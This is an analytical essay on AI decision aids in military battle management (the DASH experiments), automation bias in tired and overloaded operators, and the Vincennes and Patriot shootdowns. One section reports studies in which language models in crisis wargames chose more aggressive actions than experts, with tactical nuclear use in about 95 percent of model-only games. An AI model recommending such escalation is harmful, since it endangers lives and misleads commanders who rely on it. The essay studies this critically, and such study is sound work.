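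DASH 2 used the weapon-matching problem from the worked example, but with many more weapons. The software gave battle managers a ranked list of options, often with reasons. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025) reports that the machines produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than human-only teams. Two companies' tools each generated over 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

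Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the project, gave reporters the times of eight seconds and 16 minutes. From these, Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that the software produced options 400 times as fast. But in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Colonel John Ohlund, the project's director, said it was 16 times as fast. The counts do not match either. Three options in 16 minutes is about 11 an hour, whereas 6,000 is 30 times 200. The officers may have been counting different things, such as the output of one crew and of several, but without a published method, none of these ratios deserves much weight.

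The claim that errors were "on par" with people's is also hard to judge without the human error rate. About 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid, and Ohlund said that a single correction to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent. Claude described the mistakes as subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan that assigned an infrared-guided weapon despite cloud. A battle manager would have to know both the weapon and the weather to catch that mistake.

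### What 97 percent means

In DASH 3, people and software tools each had to produce whole plans. A bomber might have several possible routes, for example, each needing different tankers, jamming and reconnaissance. Six company teams and one military team built the tools, and US, Canadian and British personnel made plans for comparison. Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 percent of the humans' plans.

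Ohlund himself gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately took people outside their normal training, put them under stress and gave them an hour to solve problems that ranged from airstrikes to protecting a drifting Navy ship. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The people and the software got about 20 pages of briefing material, but the company behind the winning tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the text for its software, and nobody did anything similar for the people.

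Picking the best of seven tools also inflates the result. If all seven were 85 percent reliable and the judges graded 30 plans from each, the highest score would average about 93 percent by chance. Luck of that size cannot explain the gap between 97 and 48, but the typical tool's score would better indicate how a tool bought by a headquarters might perform. The Air Force has not released that score.

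A plan can be viable without being good. Henley does not explain who judged the plans or whether the judges knew which ones came from software. The organisers introduced weather by hand because their simulation could not fully include it, so the 97 percent figure is weak evidence that the tools no longer made the kind of mistake seen in DASH 2. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action was only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. If every step were 97 percent reliable and nobody caught any errors, about two-thirds of plans would be free of errors (0.97¹³ = 0.67).

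According to Ohlund, the human planners were often overwhelmed by the new information and forgot or misremembered it. A simpler aid, such as a searchable table of ranges, sensors and success rates, might have prevented many of the mistakes while leaving people to write the plans. DASH 3 did not compare the planning tools with one, so it is unclear how much of the tools' advantage came from planning and how much from remembering the briefing.

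No public account of the DASH experiments mentions how much the participants had slept. The Air Force Research Laboratory's human-performance unit collected workload data in DASH 2, but the official article gives no results. After a further experiment in July 2026, Elizabeth Frost of the same laboratory claimed that a well-designed team of people and software could free up operators' mental resources, but Henley reports the claim without figures in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. The experiments therefore provide some evidence about helping overloaded people but none about helping sleepy ones.

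The Air Force has since begun joining the tools together. In May 2026, an experiment called MASH connected software from different companies, so that one tool proposed actions, a second matched weapons to them and a third added the supporting forces. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and a week later completed five or six with the tool. Some of that improvement may have come from the week's practice, and the Air Force was still analysing the data when DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* covered the event. Errors can also build up when tools are connected in sequence. If each of the three tools were right 90 percent of the time and none corrected another's mistakes, the final plan would be right 73 percent of the time.

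### How many options to show

A commander has to check the plans before choosing one, which can use up most of the time the software saved. If checking takes two minutes a plan, the three human plans in DASH 2 would take 22 minutes in all, 16 to write and six to check. The software's ten plans would take eight seconds to write and 20 minutes to check. If the software showed only three plans, the total would be just over six minutes. Most of the possible time saving therefore depends on showing fewer plans.

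A longer list is also more likely to contain a bad plan, and the commander does not know which plan it is. Even if 97 percent of plans are viable, a list of ten has a 26 percent chance of including at least one that won't work, assuming the errors are independent. If only 70 percent are viable, that chance rises to 97 percent.

Ranking the plans and showing only the best few helps, but it makes the choice depend more on the score. If the true merit of plans varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, and random scoring errors also have a standard deviation of 10, the highest-scoring plan out of ten will look about 22 points better than average but really be about 11 better. Out of 300 plans, the number per problem if 20 problems have 6,000 solutions, the highest-scoring plan will look 41 points better and really be 20 better. The wider search finds a better plan but exaggerates its merit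 by 20 points instead of 11, because a high score comes partly from errors in the plan's favour. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. A systematic omission is worse than random error. If the score ignores danger to civilians and reckless plans are faster, a longer search will tend to find more reckless plans.

Psychologists disagree about whether having many options is a burden. When Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd pooled 50 experiments in 2010, mostly on consumer choices, the average effect was close to zero, although results varied widely between experiments. Later work found that extra options did more harm when they were hard to compare and when people did not already know what they wanted. Commanders often know roughly what they want, and Gary Klein's studies in the 1980s found that fire commanders seldom compared alternatives. They usually thought of one workable action,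 imagined how it would unfold and changed it if they foresaw trouble. Software that tested the commander's own plan might suit such people better than software that offered ten others.

The order in which a system lists options also affects which one a commander chooses. Anchoring is the tendency for a first figure or suggestion to bias later judgements towards it, even when people know it is arbitrary. In a flight-planning experiment, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) found that when a computer suggested a poor route early on, some pilots and dispatchers accepted it when they might otherwise have found a better one. A ranked list favours its first plan in the same way, and also gives that plan a high score.

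The Air Force may come to rely more heavily on such rankings. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund describes a "human-on-the-loop" arrangement in which the computer makes, prioritises and sequences all the recommendations, and the person makes only "some final decisions". The commander would then rarely see a low-ranked plan.

A commander could reduce anchoring by sketching a rough plan before opening the list of options. The software could also show the best plan beside one that takes a different approach, instead of showing two that differ by one tanker. It could show the assumption each plan depends on and alert the commander when that assumption no longer holds, such as when cloud arrives and the plan relies on clear skies. Tired commanders might benefit most from such alerts, given the laboratory results on announced changes, but nobody appears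 to have tested this on them.

### Models and experts in wargames

The DASH tools answered short tactical problems with fairly clear limits. Decisions in a political crisis are harder to score, so researchers have compared models' choices with those of experienced people. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues had teams drawn from 214 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then gave language models the same decisions.

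The models and the experts broadly agreed on the overall response but differed over particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. The models' choices varied by model and by whether the model decided directly or first simulated a discussion among the players. These simulated discussions were poor and implausibly harmonious. The experts were also guessing about a war that has not happened, so their choices can't be treated as the correct answer, but the differences give a commander reason to ask why a model recommends a forceful option.

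These models are now several generations old. In 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had newer ones play against one another as leaders of nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95 percent of the games. No people played the same games, so the result cannot show whether the models were more aggressive than human experts would have been. A model may also treat a fictional war differently from a real one.

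Lamparth and colleagues told the models to simulate players with extreme characters, including pacifists and aggressive sociopaths, and found that this made no significant difference to the decisions. If newer models behave the same way, a commander who asks one for a cautious plan and a bold plan may get two versions of the same idea, and may still need a staff officer who disagrees to get a real alternative.

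## How rested and tired people check a machine's advice

A commander who gets a plan from software can check it, change it or approve it unread. Keeping a person in charge protects against the software's mistakes only if that person checks the plan and catches them. Rested people often fail at this. Far fewer experiments have tested tired people, and their results would surprise most people.

### How wrong advice gets through

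Psychologists use two overlapping terms for checking a machine too little. Complacency means watching an automated process less closely than its reliability justifies, and automation bias is a similar failing in using a machine's advice. Either can lead to errors of commission or omission. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice, such as a plan that sends an infrared-guided weapon into cloud. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm, such as a ship that the radar software never tracked. Such over-reliance contributed to Patriot missile crews shooting down friendly aircraft in 2003.

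Trusting a good aid is not a bias in itself, since an aid that people had to redo from scratch would save no work. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, k the chance that a check catches a wrong one, L the harm it would do and c the cost of a check. Checking is worthwhile if

e × k × L > c

If 2 percent of recommendations are wrong and a check catches 80 percent of those, checking is worthwhile when a wrong recommendation does more than about 63 times as much harm as the check itself. Almost any decision to use a weapon meets that condition. Overload increases the harm from checking, however, because other tasks have to wait during a 20-second check.

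Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, distinguish three ways people come to follow wrong advice. With the infrared-guided weapon, one officer might never open the weather report. A second might read that it was cloudy and assume the software had allowed for this. A third might look at the word "overcast" without taking it in, which the researchers call "looking-but-not-seeing".

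The three failures need different remedies. Putting the weather beside the plan would help the first officer, but the second has already read it and needs a reason to doubt the software. The third might do better if they had to enter the cloud cover themselves. In earlier experiments that Manzey and colleagues describe, between 21 and 75 percent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and most of those who followed it had skipped part of the check. Only a minority of those who completed the check still got it wrong. But participants could open every reading they needed with a click, and the readings were clear. Intelligence about an enemy seldom is, so discounting the evidence may be a bigger problem in a headquarters than in the laboratory.

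### A night without sleep

The same three psychologists, at the Berlin Institute of Technology, had published the most direct test of tired users in 2011. They asked 32 engineering students to look after a simulated life-support system that ran by itself until something, such as a valve, broke. An alarm then came on, and the student had to find the cause, order the right repair and control the affected part by hand for the minute the repair took. As side jobs, the students recorded the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicked an icon as quickly as they could whenever it appeared.

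Half the students had an aid that diagnosed the fault and left the response to them. The other half had an aid that also carried out the whole response once the student confirmed the diagnosis. Both groups could check a diagnosis by opening the system's gauges and graphs. All the students had trained for four hours and passed a test, and the researchers had warned them that the aid could be wrong.

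Each student worked one session from 10:00 to 14:00 and another from 04:00 to 08:00 after more than 20 hours awake. The sessions were a week apart, and half the students did the night session first. Each session had five 40-minute blocks, with the aid switched off in the first and last. The aid gave its first wrong diagnosis near the end of the second session, so 16 students received it during the day session and 16 during the night session.

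| | Day | Night, awake more than 20 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent before ordering a repair | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Share of the necessary readings opened | 92% | 97% |
| Followed the first wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The aids protected performance at night. Students with an aid chose the right repair on the first try for more than 98 percent of faults, compared with 92 and 96 percent in the two blocks without one. These figures were no worse at night. Students with the more automated aid also found faults as quickly at night as by day. Those with the simpler aid were slower at first but caught up as the night went on.

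Sleepy students checked more, although the researchers had expected them to save effort by checking less. During the day, the seven students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened an average of 61.5 percent of the readings they needed for that fault, while the nine who caught it had opened all of them. This suggests that skipped checks were the main reason students followed the wrong diagnosis. The aid sounded an alarm for every fault, so the experiment did not test omission errors.

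By day, students responded to the icon a little faster when they had an aid. At night, the extra care slowed their responses as the session went on, even with the aid. They still kept up the carbon dioxide records, so not every side task suffered. On a ship, the neglected side task might be answering the radio or looking at a second screen.

The researchers think people who know they are impaired put more effort into what matters most, and students did rate their effort higher at night. Opening gauges may also have helped them stay awake. If so, the effect would depend on having time to spare. The researchers also suggest it may hold mainly when the workload is low.

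A difference between the tasks could explain why this result seems to conflict with *Feedback Blunting*. In that experiment, sleep-deprived people had to work out from wins and losses that the rules had changed, and they failed to adapt. In the Berlin experiment, each fault had a known set of readings that confirmed or contradicted the diagnosis, so a sleepy student could catch a wrong diagnosis by following a procedure. Similarly, a tired commander might check a plan well with a written checklist but still fail to notice that the situation had changed and the plan no longer fit.

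### Fifty wrong recommendations

If 50 people each received their first wrong recommendation from an aid they trusted, the Berlin rates suggest that about 22 would follow it by day (50 × 7/16) and about 3 at night (50 × 1/16). Taken literally, these rates would mean that keeping people awake at night makes them less likely to follow a wrong recommendation.

These figures are far too uncertain for that. With 16 people in each group, the 95 percent confidence intervals run from about 10 to 35 acceptances by day and from almost none to 15 at night. By a standard test for small samples, a gap as large as seven against one would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time. If one more student had made the mistake at night, that figure would have been 11 percent, and few researchers would have considered the difference established.

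Each student also saw only one wrong diagnosis. People become warier after seeing an aid fail, so the rate for a first mistake does not apply to later ones. Unlike the students in the simulator, command post staff rarely have gauges that show whether the aid is right, and they may have dozens of messages waiting while they check.

The students had also lost only one night's sleep. Their average reaction time on the psychomotor vigilance test rose modestly, from 293 to 309 milliseconds. They knew they were tired because they had been up all night. Hartzler and colleagues noted that people judge their own fatigue poorly, so sailors who sleep five hours a night for months may think they are coping. If the students took extra care because they knew they were impaired, crews who are used to being tired may not do the same.

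### More checking without more accuracy

A later experiment on the same simulator separated the effects of the body clock from those of lost sleep. In *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, Clegg, Wickens and colleagues tested 49 people at either five in the morning or five in the afternoon, without keeping anyone up. The morning group checked the oxygen and nitrogen levels more often, much like the sleepy students in Berlin. The first time the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, the morning group also took more steps to check it than they had for a correct one, while the afternoon group did not.

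But the extra checking did not help them find the fault. Accuracy, the share of attempted repairs that were correct, was 89 percent when the aid was right and fell to 17 percent when the aid was first wrong, with no significant difference between morning and afternoon. When the aid later disappeared, accuracy rose to 66 percent. People therefore did much better with no diagnosis than with a wrong one, although the earlier failure may have made them more careful.

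Differences in training may explain why checking worked in Berlin but failed here. Clegg and colleagues gave participants 30 to 40 minutes of slides on the life-support task and a five-minute practice, while the Berlin participants had four hours of training and a test. Someone who opens the right gauge still has to know what a leaking valve looks like on it. A log showing that an officer opened the source material is therefore weak evidence that the officer could have recognised a mistake in it.

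The same participants also did a second task that involved several jobs at once. The early-morning group noticed 64 percent of the red warning lights, which were low-priority signals, compared with 85 percent in the afternoon. The difference appeared only when another part of the task was at its hardest. As in Berlin, performance held up on the main job but fell on a less important one.

Long, dull work had a different effect. In *The Impact Of Automation Reliability And Operator Fatigue On Performance And Reliance* (Wohleber, Calhoun and colleagues, 2016), 131 psychology students each supervised several simulated drones for two hours. They had not lost sleep, but boredom tired them. In one task, software put red boxes around the tanks it identified as enemies and recommended whether to authorise a strike. The students had 20 seconds to confirm or change each recommendation. Friendly and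 enemy tanks differed only slightly in shape and gun length. The software was right 86.7 percent of the time for half the students and 60 percent for the rest.

Students followed the aid's strike recommendations less as time went on, especially when the aid was unreliable, even though tired students could have saved effort by confirming everything. According to the fuller report by Wohleber et al. (2019), they followed the aid more than its accuracy justified at first, and less than it justified by the end. With the less reliable aid, the students' accuracy held for 45 minutes, fell over the next hour and recovered in the last 15 minutes, when they could see that the mission was nearly over.

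Students may agree less often with an aid without checking it any better. The researchers suggest that tired students stopped judging the software's advice because doing so had become one more chore, and relied on their own look at the tanks instead. That was a poor strategy for those whose software was right nearly nine times in ten. The same team had earlier made the simulation much busier, and the overload also led people to use the aid less and leave more images unexamined.

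These experiments suggest a danger that bored or overloaded operators will stop using an aid that is right. They offer little support for the idea that tired people approve whatever a machine recommends. An armed force that measures only how often its staff overrule the software could mistake the rejection of good advice for healthy scepticism.

### More automation and the return to manual

An aid can also stop working because of a broken network, jamming or a power cut, and the person must then take over the task, which is called the return to manual. In the last block in Berlin, which had no aid, students who had used the more automated aid found faults more slowly at night than by day, while those who had used the simpler aid had no extra trouble at night. The more automated aid, which had helped most while it worked, therefore left tired users worse prepared to do without it. The evidence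 is thin because the differences were at or just beyond the usual limit of statistical significance.

The 2014 pooled analysis of 18 experiments, described earlier, used rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1, to measure whether performance improved or worsened as the degree of automation rose. The average correlation was +0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after the automation broke down. In the six experiments that compared aids that only analysed information with aids that also chose an action, the averages were +0.68 and −0.90.

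The −0.90 is the main basis for the advice to stop automating before the choice of action, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of those six experiments seem to have measured the return to manual control, both by the Berlin group with the life-support simulator. One of them appears to be the sleep-loss experiment, so its result and the −0.90 are not independent evidence. The method also used only the order of the results, so it cannot show how much further performance falls when a more automated aid fails.

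The mechanism is still plausible. People remember decisions they made themselves better than decisions they watched, so an operator who has been confirming a machine's choices will remember less about them when the machine stops. The researchers who pooled the experiments recommend having people do at least some of the choosing and acting if a sudden takeover would be dangerous. For a tired crew, however, sharing the work gives up some of the protection that the more automated aid provided in Berlin.

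It is also unclear whether people follow wrong advice more often when the machine does more. Manzey and colleagues describe a study of pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft. Wrong advice left the pilots worse off than no advice, and more so if the aid recommended an action as well as naming the problem. Some pilots followed the wrong advice although they could feel the aircraft behaving differently. In the Berlin experiment, the two aids did not differ in this respect. In another experiment with the life-support task, people with the most automated aid spent longer checking its diagnoses, perhaps only because they had more time.

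Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so researchers should study how people work in the real setting and base design principles on that. This is a serious objection to applying the correlations to an operations centre, where one failure may affect several people and programs at once. It weakens the basic warning less, because people who lose a skill in a simple task are unlikely to retain it fully in a harder one. The practical answer is to switch the aid off during exercises, including at four in the morning, and see how the crew copes.

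### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Most of these participants were students supervising machinery. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested a military decision on a much larger sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own forces or an enemy. They then received advice said to come from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

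People changed their answers 23 percent of the time. How often they switched after an algorithm's advice depended on their background in AI. The researchers' model gives rates of 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience, 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and 16 percent for those with the most. They compare this pattern to the overconfidence of beginners, who know enough to trust a technology but too little to see its limits. If the comparison holds, a short introductory course could make soldiers trust AI more without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

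However, switching does not necessarily show bias. In the practice rounds, participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 out of five aircraft, or 53 percent, when guessing would have given them half. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, and nobody had told participants that the advice was right only half the time. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who takes a machine's advice than of who relies on it too much.

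Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Cadets changed 14 percent of their answers and civilians 23 percent according to the paper's summary tables, but 6.5 and 11.6 percent according to its text. By either count, cadets switched about 60 percent as often as civilians. The researchers conclude that cadets trust algorithms more appropriately and suggest that military education may be why.

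Another explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, against 52 percent for the civilians, and people who can identify the aircraft themselves need less advice. The civilians also took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues argue that this three-year gap matters little, partly because the aircraft task had not changed. The cadets were volunteers who spent about 12 minutes on the survey for a small amount of course credit. The study was not designed to test them when tired, so their results don't show how officers would treat advice at the end of a long night.

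Time limits may impair people's checking of a machine's advice more than lost sleep does. *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026), an opinion article in Stanford University's student newspaper, describes experiments by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. When an AI assistant was wrong, users still followed it about three-quarters of the time, and they felt more confident in their answers even after it had misled them. A 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds that they would accept a faulty answer instead of overriding it.

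Tripling the odds would raise a rate of three-quarters to 90 percent, because three-quarters is odds of three to one and tripling them gives nine to one. This assumes that the comparison started from three-quarters, which Gupta does not say. The finding concerns ordinary users of AI and is reported here second-hand, so it is weaker evidence about a headquarters than it appears from the numbers. But the direction of the effect makes sense, because the sleepy students in Berlin caught the wrong diagnosis by spending extra time on it. The officer who said he could approve 80 targets an hour with Maven would have 45 seconds for each. A check as long as the Berlin students' would take half of that time, even if all the evidence were one click away.

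### Testing the remedies

The most commonly proposed remedies are to have people practise with machine failures, show them the machine's confidence, explain its advice, and ask for their own judgement first. None of the experiments described here tested any of these remedies on people who had lost sleep.

Practice with an aid that sometimes fails is the best-supported way to get people to check its advice. In the earlier Berlin research, people who had never seen the aid fail checked it less thoroughly than those who had seen it fail in training. Manzey and colleagues also found that failures affected later behaviour more strongly than a run of correct advice did. Warning people that the aid can fail is much less effective, since the seven students who followed the wrong diagnosis by day had all heard that warning.

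Such practice has to be repeated, especially when the aid is good. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. The better aid can still be safer overall. If an aid is wrong in 10 percent of cases and people accept 30 percent of its mistakes, 3 decisions in 100 go wrong. If it is wrong in 1 percent of cases and people accept 60 percent of its mistakes, only 0.6 in 100 do. But users of the more accurate aid see mistakes so rarely that they learn little from ordinary work, so exercises have to include failures. Too many failures in an exercise could teach them to ignore a good aid.

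Displaying the machine's confidence can help if it is accurate. For example, software might mark 80 of 100 recommendations as high confidence and 20 as low. If 2 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second are wrong, there are 5.6 mistakes on average, 4 of them in the low-confidence group. An overloaded officer with time for only 20 checks could spend them all on that group. If the labels were unrelated to accuracy, the same 20 checks would cover only about one of the mistakes.

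In the aircraft experiments, the researchers described some aids as extensively tested and others as still in testing, but chose at random whether the advice was right in both cases. In the nine-country sample, people were more likely to switch their answers when the aid was described as extensively tested, but by less than two percentage points. Cadets responded more strongly, changing 8.5 percent of their answers after advice from a "tested" source, compared with 4.6 percent otherwise. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-judged trust, which it would be if the label were true. An officer trained to respect test results therefore depends on somebody having done the tests under realistic conditions.

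Explanations have a weaker record. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs get users to engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. A fluent paragraph about why a weapon suits a target gives a tired officer more to read and comes from the same software that made the recommendation. The students in Berlin had gauges that the aid did not control. A link to the original weather report comes closer to providing that kind of independent check than any explanation the planning software could write.

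The last remedy is to record a person's own judgement before showing the machine's, which should reduce anchoring. Both aircraft experiments did this and people still switched to wrong advice, so recording a judgement first does not remove the problem. The experiments cannot show how much the order helped, because neither included a group that saw the advice first.

Recording the judgement also shows which cases need a closer look, because the officer and the aid will disagree on some of them. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the aid is right 90 percent of the time and the officer alone 80 percent. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree in 26 cases out of 100 and both be wrong in 2. A check that settled every disagreement correctly would therefore cut the errors from the aid's 10 to 2. If fatigue lowered the officer's accuracy to 65 percent, they would disagree in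 38 cases and both be wrong in 3.5. That is still fewer errors than the aid would make alone, but settling the disagreements would require a second person with time to check, when the watch is least likely to have one.

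## Identifying friend, enemy and civilian under time pressure

An air-defence crew seldom has a second person free to settle a disagreement. An aircraft at 380 knots covers ten nautical miles in 95 seconds, and the crew may have about that long to decide whether it is an enemy, an airliner or one of their own. Official inquiries into two wartime shootdowns describe opposite failures. In 1988, a warship's crew gave reports that contradicted the correct data in its computers. In 2003, the software showed a missile crew the wrong symbol, which they read correctly.

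### The clues

Radar tracking gives an aircraft's course and speed. To learn more, the crew sends a coded radio signal that makes the aircraft's transponder reply, a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). Of the reply modes, Modes 1 and 2 are military, any aircraft can use Mode 3, and Mode 4 is encrypted. A correct Mode 4 reply is strong evidence of a friend because an enemy can't easily fake it. The lack of a Mode 4 reply is much weaker evidence of an enemy, since a friend's transponder may have failed and civilian aircraft don't have Mode 4.

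Airliners and military aircraft can be hard to tell apart by speed or route. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reports that in the Persian Gulf that summer, an Airbus normally climbed at 350 to 370 knots, while Iranian F-14 fighters patrolled at 350 to 400. Civilian air routes covered at least half of the navigable water, and Iranian military aircraft sometimes flew along them. Altitude was more useful, because crews were unlikely to treat anything above 25,000 feet as a threat.

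Experience could also mislead a crew. In the month before the shootdown, US ships challenged 150 aircraft by radio. Only two were airliners, although more than a thousand airline flights crossed the Gulf every week. A crew that relied on past challenges would have expected the next one to involve a military aircraft.

Software can measure an aircraft's height, speed and course and test them against rules, but it cannot measure what the pilot intends. Aegis, the US Navy's combined radar and weapon-control system, left people to decide what type of aircraft a track was. In 2003 Patriot, the US Army's ground-based missile system, went further by classifying tracks automatically and showing the crew a symbol for the result.

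### Iran Air Flight 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was firing at Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai. The Airbus left 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used, and its course took it towards the ship. Seven minutes after takeoff, the Vincennes shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

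The ship's computers recorded the radar data and many of the operators' button presses, so investigators could compare these records with what the crew said.

| | Recorded by the ship's system | Reported or recalled by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Mode 3 throughout | Mode 2, with a code linked to Iranian F-14s |
| Height, ten miles from the ship | 12,950 feet and climbing | 7,800 feet and descending |
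| Speed | About 380 knots | 445 knots |
| Route | About 3.4 miles from the centre of a 20-mile-wide airway | Off the route and turning to attack |

The military code probably came from a different aircraft. A sailor responsible for identification had selected the airliner as it left the airport and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. His equipment accepted transponder replies only from a small zone, which he had to move by hand to follow an aircraft. The zone stayed over Bandar Abbas after the airliner had left, so a military aircraft on the ground there could have replied. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. The sailor announced a possible F-14, and another operator put that label on the large screen.

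The false report of a descent is harder to explain. The four large screens used by the captain and his senior staff could not show height. Height appeared only as a number on a small readout at each console, so to tell whether the aircraft was climbing, someone had to read the number, remember it and read it again. A petty officer whose readout must have shown a steady climb called out that the aircraft was descending. He repeated his warnings whenever the crowded voice circuit fell silent, and by the end he was reportedly yelling. The captain's adviser on air threats had the same figures in front of him but passed on the report without looking, later telling the inquiry that he had "no reason to doubt" the warnings.

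Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment": once the petty officer was sure he was tracking an F-14, his mind rejected data that did not fit. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, also thought the petty officer might have called out the distance, which was falling, and that listeners might have mistaken it for height. Some later analysts have proposed a mix-up of track numbers. The ship had first labelled the airliner 4474 and then 4131, and the old number passed to an aircraft 110 miles away. The recordings show that one operator called up 4474 for five seconds about two minutes before the launch. He would have seen a speed of 448 knots, close to the crew's wrong figure for the airliner, but a height of 11,900 feet, which does not match their figure. Fogarty found no confusion of tracks on the data link between ships, but someone could still have read the wrong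 aircraft's data.

Faulty memory added to the confusion. The airliner passed through 7,800 feet as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit, but at least some of the crew seem to have remembered that altitude as a reading from before the launch.

The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and he spent most of it on the gunboats. One of his guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so hard to bring the other to bear that books and equipment fell from the consoles. Only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and his decision, which left enough time for his adviser to glance at a number but not for a discussion.

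The officers who reviewed the case disagreed about whether a correct altitude report would have saved the airliner. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack and so much else looked hostile. General George Crist, who headed US forces in the region, wrote that the false report "may have been pivotal". Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the combat system's data.

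Two crew members of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, recalled judging the same aircraft to be a civilian flight, and their captain decided that it was no threat to his ship. It was therefore possible to read the evidence correctly, but the Sides was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not heading for it. On the Vincennes, one officer stood up and said that the track might be a commercial aircraft. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the track remained labeled as an F-14.

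The crew also gave too much weight to the airliner's silence. They sent five radio warnings on a military frequency and four on the civilian distress frequency, but the wording of those four did not make clear which aircraft the ship was calling. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy after take-off to be listening to the distress frequency.

Crist attributed the petty officer's behaviour partly to physiological fatigue, along with stress and combat. The published report does not give anyone's hours of sleep. The shootdown happened at about 10:24 local time, about 40 minutes after the crew went to battle stations, so overload is much easier to establish than sleepiness.

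### TADMUS: drawing the trend

The inquiry recommended adding an option to show altitude on the large screens and making the transponder zone follow the selected aircraft. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci also promised psychological testing for Aegis operators.

The Navy then began a longer research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. Its researchers built a prototype display to go beside the existing one. For the selected track, it plotted height against distance as a line and marked the reach of each side's weapons on the same graph. Flight 655 climbed from 9,200 feet at 22 miles away to nearly 13,000 feet at ten miles, so its line would have sloped visibly upward. Another panel listed the evidence for and against each possible identity. This could help someone who had already decided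 the track was an F-14, because the contrary evidence would stay on the screen without anyone having to look for it.

Kelly, Morrison and Hutchins tested the prototype with eight teams of experienced naval officers in simulated coastal crises (*Impact of Naturalistic Decision Support on Tactical Situation Awareness*, 1996). With the new display, the teams identified more of the important contacts early, asked fewer questions to clarify the situation and took more defensive actions against imminent threats.

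These improvements in decisions are real, but they address only half of the question that the Vincennes raised. A count of defensive actions against threats shows whether a crew will protect their ship, but not how often they would fire on an airliner. That error is so rare that an experiment with eight teams could hardly measure it. The experiment also put its teams under time pressure without depriving them of sleep.

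In the TADMUS study *Adaptive Team Coordination*, Entin and Serfaty (1999) trained naval teams to change how they coordinated when stress and workload rose, for example by passing on information before anyone asked for it. Trained teams outperformed untrained ones. On the Vincennes, however, the petty officer volunteered a great deal of information that was wrong, so teams that report promptly also need someone to check the important reports against the display.

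### The Tornado and the F/A-18

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the screen showed the symbol for one coming directly at the battery. The Patriot crew interrogated the track, got no reply and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

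The crew therefore read the display correctly. The software misclassified the aircraft because its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, rather than the few types Iraq might have had, and were broad enough to include a Tornado coming in to land. The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional education, lists speed, range, height and angle of descent among the factors the software analysed. A "missile" symbol shows the crew the result of that analysis but not how narrowly the track met the criteria.

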